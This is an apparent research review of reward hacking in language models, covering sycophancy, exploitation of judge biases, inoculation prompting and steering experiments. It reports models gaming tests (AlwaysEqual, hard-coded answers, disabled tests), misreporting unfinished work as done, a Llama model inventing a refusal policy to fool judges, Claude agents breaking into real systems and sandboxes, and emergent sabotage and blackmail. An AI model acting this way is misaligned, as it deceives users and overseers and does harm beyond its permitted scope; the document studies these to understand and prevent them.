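Comparisons between commercial models are less reassuring. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that o3 gave in to false pressure more often than GPT-4.1 (18.0% versus 13.0%). However, GPT-4.1 accepted so many claims from the start that it had few left to give in on.

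A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) added wrong hints to hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 adopted the hinted answer on 8 of 100 problems and GPT-3.5 on none, but on easier problems GPT-3.5 adopted it 24% to 32% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a model needs some skill to build a plausible path from its own working to a wrong answer.

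That explanation doesn't fit the failures very well. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), which reports the same pattern, describes eight cases in which the stronger model derived the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted answer anyway. The model may have taken the hint as an instruction about what to answer, or it may have deferred to someone it knew was mistaken. The second possibility is closer to what the argument predicts.

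Reward isn't the only source of this deference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five families of models. Even the versions trained only to predict text leaned towards a claim in the prompt, which rewards for agreement can't have caused. Those rewards could help explain why models drop an answer as soon as the user objects, a habit that was largely absent from those versions and present in every version with further training.

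These tests mostly use questions with known answers, where developers can easily penalise flattery. Overpraise of a business plan is harder to detect, so it may not decline with model size as flattery on factual questions does.

### Reading about a judge's weaknesses

The GPT-4o update included a direct reward for pleasing users, so it can't show whether a model would exploit a weakness in its judge that it had only read about. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model that did so, as a test case for people who look for hidden aims in AI systems (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

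They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues later did with o3. The documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and penalising advice to see a doctor. The training taught the model about these biases but hardly changed its behaviour.

The researchers next trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by having it imitate examples and then with RL. They never rewarded it for exploiting the other five, one of which was a preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. After this training, the model exploited those five much more often too.

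A further test used biases that had not appeared in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which included the claim that reward models favor text formatted as computer code, and then answered a question about a different article. The trained model sometimes put its answer in that format. To check that it hadn't just become suggestible, the researchers took the rate at which it followed preferences attributed to reward models and subtracted the rate for preferences attributed to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The difference was close to zero before the model was rewarded for exploiting biases, and rose as that training went on.

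When the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behaviour. Chocolate in recipes would not by itself lead a model to write poems about poems, but the documents connected the two by stating that reward models favour both.

So knowledge of the judge had little effect until training rewarded the model for using it. After that, the knowledge determined which unrewarded behaviours the model adopted. This supports a link between capability and exploitation that doesn't depend on finding each flaw by trial and error, because a model that knows more about its judges could extend the same few rewarded exploits to more situations.

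The experiment shows that this can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Marks and colleagues deliberately rewarded dozens of exploits that all had the same explanation, whereas ordinary training would mix fewer exploits with a great deal of honest work. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the result in another model, Llama 3.3, which is open and has 70 billion parameters. The model picked up the unrewarded biases when trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, but less so when trained only to imitate high-scoring answers.

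The invented biases are not much stranger than real ones. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to search for biases and found that a leading open reward model often favours redundant spacing and made-up content.

### Training against judges that reason

An obvious remedy is a judge that is harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before giving a score do better. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, whose scores from 0 to 9 represented what they wanted. They trained smaller Qwen models to predict these scores and used those models as judges in RL.

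Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Models trained with RL against these judges earned nearly full marks from them, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, though they fell even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters.

Other small judges learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Models trained against these judges earned high scores from the reference judge too, so the training appeared to have worked. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and the result of training models against it.

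| Small judge | Agreement | High final scores from the reference judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | No |
| 8 billion, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 4 billion, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers was a poor guide to the results of training against it. The smallest judge in the table agreed with the reference judge less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet training against the smallest judge produced far higher final scores. RL makes unusual answers common if they score well, and a judge's record on ordinary answers doesn't show how it will score unusual ones.

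An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained against the smallest of these judges, was asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. It refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it from writing text. It added a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy banning what the user had asked for. It did much the same in all 100 examples that the researchers inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this trick, but the judge was still misled.

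The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. In another version of the experiment, where the judges compared pairs of answers, a Llama model learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own requirements.

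For these models, stronger judges moved the gap to where the experiment's scores didn't measure it. When the small judge didn't reason, the researchers could measure a gap between it and the reference judge. Having the small judge imitate the reference judge's reasoning largely removed that gap, apparently by giving both judges the same blind spots. A gap remained between what the two judges rewarded and what any person who wanted an essay would want.

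A better judge can also close the gap, as it did in the repaired reading experiment, where the reward model was given the passage it needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues' small judges instead became more like another judge, which helps only as far as that judge can be trusted.

The Llama model fooled its reference judge without great insight, though it had only a fraction of the judge's parameters. Its scores from that judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, as if it had happened on something that worked. A more capable model might find such an exploit sooner, but a weak model with enough attempts can also find what a strong judge overlooks.

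## Learned habit or deliberate pursuit of reward

The Llama model that fooled its judge relied on one trick, refusing to write what it was asked for. If the judge stopped rewarding refusals, the model might keep refusing, or it might look for another trick. In August 2026, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, made a similar distinction about training in general. Training can instil a habit that stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation, or it can produce a model that pursues reward and changes its behaviour when it learns that something else will score better.

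His example of a habit is the prose of Claude Fable 5, which has mannerisms that many people dislike. He suspects that model judges rewarded these mannerisms during training. When a user tells Fable that a mannerism is annoying, Fable will agree and accurately explain why it doesn't work on that reader, but then use it again.

He cites the break-ins of summer 2026 as evidence of flexible pursuit. In one of them, AI agents from OpenAI taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. The agents had to work out how an unfamiliar system was set up and combine several methods of attack, which a fixed routine could not have done.

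We can distinguish habit from deliberate pursuit of reward by changing what the model knows about which behaviour earns reward. Suppose a model has learned to submit AlwaysEqual, an object that passes a sorting test without sorting anything, and the programmer tells it that her tests now catch this. A model acting out of habit submits AlwaysEqual anyway, while a model pursuing reward either sorts the list or looks for another flaw.

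By this test, Fable's mannerisms are weaker evidence of habit than they seem. Fable can learn from the user's complaint what this user likes, but not what a judge would reward. If Fable were seeking reward from a judge that checks only for the mannerism, it would have reason to keep using it however much the user objected. nostalgebraist points out that a judge trying to assess users' satisfaction would notice the irritation, so Fable can't be pursuing that kind of judge's approval, but this doesn't rule out a cruder judge.

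The distinction may also be a matter of degree. One commenter argued that more varied training would make habits more sophisticated by tying them to more features of the situation. Enough such habits could look very much like deliberate pursuit of reward.

### Why the same models are useful

nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues found. What puzzles him is how well the same models behave in ordinary work. Someone who knew only how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests would expect it to be nearly useless to a programmer, since it would look for a way to cheat whenever it got a task.

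Yet he uses Sol almost every day and isn't sure he has ever seen it cheat. Much of this work is discussing how to design software, which has no hidden answer to steal. He then builds what they discussed, and users complain if it's bad. When he asks Sol to write code, it does, and it avoids altering tests so consistently that he often has to push it to delete outdated ones. It has faults that training may have caused, such as not mentioning flaws in its work that it has probably detected.

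Nostalgebraist's tentative explanation is that models behave differently when a task looks graded. Training tasks and benchmarks are usually easy to tell apart from a real user's messages, and he thinks models can usually tell the difference. People make a similar adjustment when they leave school. In a history class, he sometimes picked the longest answer to a multiple-choice question because the teacher wrote the correct ones in more detail, but he doesn't look for a marking scheme in his job.

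Recognising a graded training task is different from recognising a safety test. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary use, and improve the disguise when a model recognises the test. People who write training tasks don't have this reason to disguise them, because they want to make clear what counts as success. So graded tasks may keep recognisable features that models can learn.

His own informal comparison fits this idea. When he gave Claude models a numerical score to improve, they focused narrowly on it and found solutions that suited only the score. The score often came from a copy of the same model applying a rubric. When he instead put the rubric in the prompt as a guide to what he wanted, the solutions came much closer to that, though they were perhaps slightly worse by the rubric. He hasn't studied this systematically, and the two versions differ in more than whether the task looks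 graded. A score after every attempt also gives the model something to optimise step by step.

### Skills that carry over further than cheating

Sol is better at software design than its predecessors, and nostalgebraist has heard that the main difference between them is more RL on a wider range of tasks. He assumes that this RL didn't train software design directly, since it is hard to score. If so, Sol's programming skill carried over from tasks with graders to conversations without them, but its cheating didn't. He claims more generally that the abilities models gain from RL carry over further than the misbehaviour does. He finds this surprising, because exploiting a flawed grader would have been rewarded throughout training.

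If he is right, premise 5, that the motivation carries over to situations outside training, holds only for those that resemble training. A model could have a strong incentive to exploit its judges, learn to pursue their approval, and still do honest work for most of its users.

Bronson Schoen, who worked on the metagaming study and the o3 experiments, doubts that the skill carried over in this way. Developers routinely have models grade work against rubrics that other models have written, and Schoen would be surprised if they never did this for software design. If they did, Sol may be good at design because training rewarded good design.

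Another commenter went further and suggested that coding agents get most of their helpfulness from RL too. The training would use prompts that look like real work and rubrics too complicated for a model to guess. If a model assumes its reward depends on many aspects of helpfulness, doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well.

Suppose, for example, that a rubric checks only one of ten requirements, and the model doesn't know which. Honest work that meets eight of the ten gets an average reward of 0.8. A shortcut that meets only one gets an average of 0.1 if the model picks the requirement at random, so even a model that cares only about reward should do the honest work. But if the model can pick the right requirement more than 80% of the time, the shortcut gets a higher average reward.

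On this account, Sol's good behaviour could itself be reward-seeking, and it would be less secure than nostalgebraist's account implies. Premise 2 leads us to expect that models that are better at predicting their judges would find the rubrics easier to guess. More complicated rubrics could stay hard to guess, but only if developers improved them as fast as the models improved at guessing.

### Schoen's objections and Greenblatt's experience

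Schoen replied more broadly that the evidence, which Schoen thinks is growing across models, contradicts nostalgebraist's thesis, and that the thesis gives too much weight to one person's experience. Schoen argued that other users often see models exploit tests in everyday programming, and that there is no mystery about why models don't cheat all the time, because nobody claims that they do.

nostalgebraist answered that he could accept all the observations. His claim was that the behaviour depends on context, so some users would see it and others wouldn't. Schoen thought this much weaker and more reasonable than the impression his original argument gave. That seems fair, but the weaker claim is still worth testing, and the o3 experiments don't refute it. They mostly used programming exercises and staged dilemmas, which look more like tests than like a conversation with a user halfway through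 a project.

Schoen cited Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Greenblatt describes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear. On some kinds of hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

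In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could switch between jobs while waiting. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed, because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as keeping the program compatible with older code. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it admitted that it hadn't.

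nostalgebraist classes these faults as habits, because they persist even when the model understands that the user dislikes them. But some of Greenblatt's other observations look more like pursuit. He gave Opus 4.5 a checklist to complete before stopping, and it skipped steps. He had a second copy review its work, and it told the reviewer that it was short of time, though there was no time limit. He then made it write a sentence confirming that it had completed the whole checklist, and it sometimes wrote the sentence when this wasn't true. When he gave models a budget, they used that as an excuse. The aim of stopping early while appearing to have finished stayed fairly constant, while the means changed with the obstacles.

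On the other hand, a model determined to look successful would be unlikely to confess as soon as somebody asked it directly. Greenblatt takes a position between the two. He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking", but thinks much of it comes from a jumble of motivations that happened to do well in training, not from a single aim. He suspects it is closer to motivated reasoning than to a deliberate plan.

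His experience and nostalgebraist's could both be accurate, since they use the models differently. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work for long periods on tasks at the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming to see fewer problems. Several explanations fit this difference:

- The work may look graded. Greenblatt's agents often get their instructions from other programs, and automated reviewers check the results, much as in training.
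- The runs may be long and unsupervised. One commenter was usually happy with models while watching them, but came back from a long run on a few hundred tests to find that the agent had disabled 15 as "impossible" and hard-coded answers for 10 more.
- The tasks may be too hard. Another commenter thought that cheating is a last resort, because it risks discovery.

Greenblatt found cheating more common on very hard tasks that had no clear automatic score. This counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which a visible score triggers the cheating. A model might still have learned to expect a grader on such tasks, since developers also train on tasks that only a person or another model can judge.

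### The cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find secret information belonging to a fictional target. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the real targets as part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment concluded that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

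The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software where real organisations could install it. Throughout the run, it explained away signs that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they rated 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly took new evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1 in 100 of its actions.

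Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it was, but no less likely to continue. An unambiguous statement that a service was real stopped it from publishing the software there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders of which systems it was allowed to touch soon lost their effect. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next turn, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

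This case has evidence for both explanations. Mythos 5 worked for more than 1,800 actions and tried new methods when old ones failed, which a model following a fixed habit wouldn't do. But it disregarded the reminder three turns later, when the reminder still applied. A model carefully working out what its judges would accept should have kept obeying it, so the momentum looks more like a habit of pressing on.

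The incidents also leave it unclear what the models were pursuing. Finding the secret information both completed the task and earned the score, so a model focused on the task would have acted much like one focused on its score. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises, and no attempt to hide what they had done.

Another of the four incidents involved an unreleased research model whose target had gone offline. In replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if something in its environment had failed. When replayed from the point where it discovered the failure, the model gave up every time. A model that feared losing reward would do this because the promise removed the penalty, but so would a conscientious model that had only lacked permission to stop. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its exercise,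 but the command didn't work.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. This fits nostalgebraist's account, but the problem also occurs outside security exercises. Anthropic simulated software and data-engineering tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. Because the tasks had no honest solution, the results can't show whether the model was responding to that or to signs of grading.

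Anthropic found better evidence that reward-seeking can depend on context when it deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks with exploitable scoring. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models Anthropic tested did. Yet it behaved fairly normally in settings that gave no hint of a reward. A single model can therefore combine the two patterns, at least when its developers have trained it to exploit scoring.

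*RL creates split personas* (2026), a forum post, explains such combinations differently. RL teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context, and that persona has beliefs as well as values, which could include the belief that the model is in a simulation. On this account, Mythos 5 may have adopted a persona that believes nothing is real, without working out that ignoring the evidence would help it score.

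Anthropic found a possible source for such a character. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. But the excuse became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to any single cause. The persona account includes no new experiments, and the post describes it as far from proven.

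### An experiment to separate the accounts

Researchers would have to vary how a task looks and what a model believes about grading, while keeping the work the same, to decide between these accounts. The misleading reports that Greenblatt complains about would make a good subject. Researchers could give a model programming tasks that it can only partly complete, ask it plainly to list anything unfinished, and count how often its final report omits some of the unfinished work.

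Researchers would first train two copies of the model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. One copy would learn that graders of everyday programming sessions reward confident reports that omit unfinished work. The other would learn that these graders reward reports that list unfinished work first. Both copies would also read the same documents saying that users always want to know what is missing, so neither could easily assume that the user wanted an omission.

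Each copy would then do the same tasks in two settings. In one, an automated program would set the task and report a score after each attempt. In the other, the requests would come in an ordinary user's words, partway through a project. Task length and the number of messages would be the same in both.

The researchers would measure the gap between the two copies in log-odds, as in the o3 experiments. Suppose that when the task looks graded, the copy that believes graders reward omissions leaves something out 60% of the time and the other copy 20%, and that the rates in ordinary work are 31% and 30%. The gaps are then about 1.8 and 0.05, so beliefs about grading matter a great deal in the first setting and hardly at all in the second. The accounts predict different patterns:

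| Account | Gap when the task looks graded | Gap in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Near zero | Near zero |
| Pursuit only when a task looks graded | Large | Near zero |
| Pursuit of reward everywhere | Large | Large |

The suggestion about complicated rubrics belongs in the last row. If a model is honest in ordinary work only because it can't guess what its graders check, documents that reveal what they check should make it less honest in that work. If nostalgebraist is right, the documents should make little difference to ordinary work, even if the model's reports still have faults.

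The researchers could repeat the experiment with harder tasks and with longer unsupervised runs. If omissions became more common in long runs but the gap stayed near zero, the length of the run would be triggering a habit. If the gap grew, reward would be influencing the model more when it was unsupervised.

A near-zero gap in ordinary work could also mean that the model didn't recall the documents while doing that work. Asking each copy afterwards what graders reward wouldn't settle this, because the question might prompt it to recall something it hadn't used. Reminding the copies beforehand would be worse, because mentioning graders would make the ordinary work look graded. The researchers could instead teach both copies an unrelated fact about the same programming sessions, such as where users want their files saved, and check whether they act on it without a reminder. If they do and the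 gap is still near zero, forgetting is a less likely explanation.

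## Experiments that change what the model thinks is wanted

Changing a model's beliefs about what graders reward tests whether it is pursuing reward. Researchers have also told a model something new about what its developers want while keeping the reward the same.

When a model is rewarded for an exploit that it knows its developers would reject, it may also learn that going against them earns reward. If so, learning the exploit should do less harm if the model is told the exploit is allowed, and more harm if it is told the exploit is forbidden.

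### Inoculation prompting

Suppose the programmer trains a model on her sorting tests and it discovers AlwaysEqual. Each success makes AlwaysEqual more likely, and may also strengthen whatever thinking led to it, such as a willingness to ignore what she wants. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this second kind of learning:

1. Before training, developers add a line to the prompts that allows or requests the bad behaviour.
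2. They train as usual, and the exploit still earns reward. But a model that uses it is now doing what the prompt permits.
3. They take the line out again before they test or release the model.

Anthropic suggests the method for cases where better oversight would be too difficult or expensive. *Inoculation Prompting*, one of the papers that introduced it, gives a simple example in which all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answers in English, but still in capitals. The prompt already makes the model answer in Spanish, so training does less to make it a habit.

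Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method with RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about several exploits, through invented documents in some runs and hints in the prompt in others. They then trained it on programming tasks that were vulnerable to those exploits, taken from Anthropic's production training. The exploits were the same three kinds as in Beigi and colleagues' study, and included AlwaysEqual.

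The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment", and had seen it earlier in models trained to write insecure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the prompts permitted the exploits, a method called inoculation, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Ordinary safety training after the models had learned to cheat eliminated the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chats, but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus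 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

This is good evidence that the reward for an exploit doesn't by itself determine what a model learns from it, because the exploits and rewards were the same in both cases and only the prompts differed. But the tests measured misbehaviour in general, so they don't rule out that a model that cheats with permission cares about its score as much as one that cheats without it.

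### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a similar result with Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In one of their misalignment tests, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI, and in another, it could frame a colleague at a trading firm to gain influence. Compared with models that had never learned to cheat, those that had learned to cheat without permission misbehaved more on these tests, while those that had learned to cheat with permission scored about the same.

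AISI had less success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reproduced Anthropic's set-up with open models. The models cheated consistently but showed wider misbehaviour only in some tests and some runs. The researchers also trained one small model with six prompts, ranging from a request to cheat to a statement that cheating is misaligned. It learned to cheat under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to, and permitting it to cheat had no clear benefit. They ran each version only once, and this model showed little wider misbehaviour to begin with, so the result is weak evidence against inoculation.

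### Forbidding the exploit

If defiance causes the damage, a strict prohibition should make it worse. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this on Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They had trained both models on varied programming tasks with flawed scoring, without telling them about any exploits. The models came to cheat frequently and sought reward more often on some other tests, but showed essentially no wider misalignment.

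Partway through training, the researchers added a prompt with the instruction "under absolutely no circumstances should you ever, ever reward hack". Cheating and reward both fell, then soon recovered. After about 50 training steps with the prohibition, the models cheated slightly more on ImpossibleBench, but their scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

This counts against the idea that knowingly defying an instruction is enough to corrupt a model more broadly. The idea could still be right if the models had stopped paying attention to the prohibition, because they would then have seen no conflict. Their reasoning never mentioned it, even when the researchers called cheating a clear sign of a "broken, misaligned model". But the brief fall in cheating suggests that the prohibition affected them at first. RL may then have taught them to ignore that part of the prompt, which would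 be easier to learn than becoming malicious.

Some of the researchers behind the o3 experiments expect prohibition to increase reward-seeking strongly, and permission to slow its growth without stopping it. Permission could backfire if the model had not noticed a conflict. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained, for example, at first considered AlwaysEqual a legitimate solution. A line in the prompt allowing it to fool the tests might have shown it that AlwaysEqual did so.

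Nobody has tested the prediction about backfiring. Yudelson and Ivanov's result doesn't settle the prediction about prohibition, because they didn't measure how much the models' behaviour depended on what the models believed about graders.

### When the model already believes that cheating is allowed

Permission in a prompt works only if developers control the prompts. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to make a model believe, before RL began, that reward hacking was allowed. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests.

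The model seemed to accept this. It described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates, and approved more of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat through RL, it misbehaved more than cheating models given neither the documents nor the permission. Its combined misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The documents had already made it more willing to disrupt the monitoring system before RL, but excluding that test gave a similar result.

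The documents didn't help, though they should have if a model's opinion of cheating determined what it learned from cheating. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour from its original training on text, and that the documents strengthened this association but changed only what the model said. When they instead used documents to teach the model a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, cheating did make its answers to ethical questions more consequentialist.

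The o3 experiments also relied on invented documents, so the same caution applies to them. Højmark and colleagues mostly taught new facts, such as a grader's taste in quotation marks, which resembles the case where the documents worked. They also measured the models' behaviour rather than their stated opinions. Still, a model can show every sign of holding a belief without that belief shaping what it learns next.

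### Permission, or just a different prompt

Inoculation might work because a model that always sees the same line during training learns to cheat only when that line is present, whether or not the line permits cheating. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that even arbitrary fixed prompts can keep a learned trait from carrying over to other prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with an added line cheated nearly 100% of the time when the line was present and almost never without it. The line said that the test would "pass perfectly", but didn't say that anyone approved of cheating.

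This can't be the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared inoculation prompts, which ask for the bad trait, with placebo prompts in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. The inoculation prompts helped more than the placebos, and strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

But asking for a trait isn't the same as saying it is acceptable. In *Inoculation prompting*, a forum discussion of the method, one participant in the research gave up the original theory that inoculation works by making the instructions match the rewarded behaviour. The participant's revised view is that the prompt makes the model behave even worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a bad character. That would explain why "You are a malicious, evil assistant" can work as an inoculation, although it contains no honest reason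 for the behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues used that prompt while training GPT-4.1 on insecure code. The model then behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved again when its instructions described it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not make the original model misbehave.

They also trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this, but putting the line back in the prompt when asking the question raised the rate to close to 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model identify itself as Hitler again.

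These experiments trained models to imitate examples rather than using RL, and the side effects were smaller when the training was closer to Anthropic's. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, the original inoculation prompt drew misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. With a different model, adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against than worse behaviour, because models associate it less strongly with being bad.

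Inoculation also does less to prevent the exploits themselves. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes its protection against reward hacking in RL as only partial. Suppressing sycophancy isn't enough, because the model also has to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that the model rarely learned to do so on questions about greatest common divisors.

### Steering a model towards an automated grader

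*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, by the same researchers as *RL creates split personas*, tests the earlier paper's account by changing a model's activations. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt as a direction, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while it worked.

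Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let a man die and to leak secrets in staged scenarios, while steering towards the person made it less willing. In text-adventure games, steering towards the script increased killing and power-seeking but reduced deception. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, steering towards the script led to more answers that the model knew were false. Part of its reasoning was that trivia tests often count the popular misconception as correct. The model was distinguishing what a judge rewards from what is true, but it was wrong about what this judge rewards.

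Steering in either direction slightly reduced accuracy on competition mathematics, and performance on software tasks did not differ significantly between the two directions. General damage to the model's abilities therefore doesn't easily explain the changes in its behavior.

A simple belief about what earns reward doesn't explain the killing either. A model might expect a grading script to favour short answers, but a script has no obvious reason to reward a killing. The researchers think the model may adopt a different character, perhaps one that treats the task as a game to exploit. Other results don't fit a simple division into good and bad characters. Steering the model towards a human grader made it more sycophantic and also made it cheat more on ImpossibleBench, often with a long explanation that cheating was the only way to pass all the tests as requested.

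One reader pointed out that the prompts changed both the judge and the criterion, because the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged its overall quality. The reader repeated the experiment, varying the judge and the criterion separately. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for steering towards a person or overall quality, and the second is for steering towards a script or exact correctness. The reward-hacking gap measures how far the model favoured a flawed scoring rule over a good answer.

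| Direction | Chose the killing | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both differences | 54% / 88% | 13 / 23 |
| Script or person only | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 |
| Correctness or quality only | 56% / 78% | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 18 / 17 |

The model's harmful choices changed with its expectation of being marked right or wrong, while its reward hacking changed with its expectation of a machine grader. These results are for weak steering. Under stronger steering, even a random direction changed the harmful choices a lot, so those results are weak evidence.

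The model rarely reasoned about graders, and the original researchers suspect it was following habits tied to the type of task. If so, the experiment supports nostalgebraist's view that behaviour depends on whether a task looks graded, but gives little evidence of deliberate reward-seeking. A larger model might react differently. When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness in a version of Claude Fable 5, the main change was in how the model presented its work.

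### Telling a model not to exploit

A simpler method is to tell the model what is wanted. In each of their eight settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added an instruction that named the exploit and forbade it. Exploitation fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely exploited the settings even without the instruction. It fell almost to zero in the sales task, but much less on programming problems with a faulty test.

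Another experiment gave models an acceptable way to fail. In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files was empty, and models often made up an answer. When the prompt told them to skip anything they couldn't solve, the rate of made-up answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option was less effective on the programming problems.

Some of this exploitation therefore came from uncertainty about what the user would accept. But METR's instructions to o3 had almost no effect, perhaps because METR asked in general terms for honest work, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues described the exact exploit. They expect a smaller effect in real use, because developers can't write such specific instructions for exploits they haven't thought of.

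The reduction also doesn't show why a model obeys. It may obey to help the user, having learned what the user dislikes, or to get reward, perhaps having inferred what the grader will check.

### Why reward-seeking is hard to train away

Developers can often correct a wrong goal by adding training tasks where that goal leads to the wrong behaviour. If an agent has learned to go to red things instead of doors, for example, they can add a maze with blue doors. Højmark and colleagues explain that this may not work for reward-seeking, because developers have to score any task they add. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the score will do whatever earns it, so the training won't penalize reward-seeking.

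We can use Meinke's formula to compare aiming at the score with aiming at what the user wants. Suppose the model can do all of its tasks and the grader is wrong about one in ten. Aiming at the score then earns an average of 1 and aiming at what the user wants earns 0.9, so training favours the score. If the developers fix the grader, both earn 1 and training favours neither, apart from any penalty for the extra reasoning that aiming at the score requires. A model that has already learned to aim at the score can therefore continue to do so. Permission to exploit has a similar limit. It makes what the developers say they want match what they reward, which removes the reason to prefer the score but gives the model no reason to stop pursuing it.

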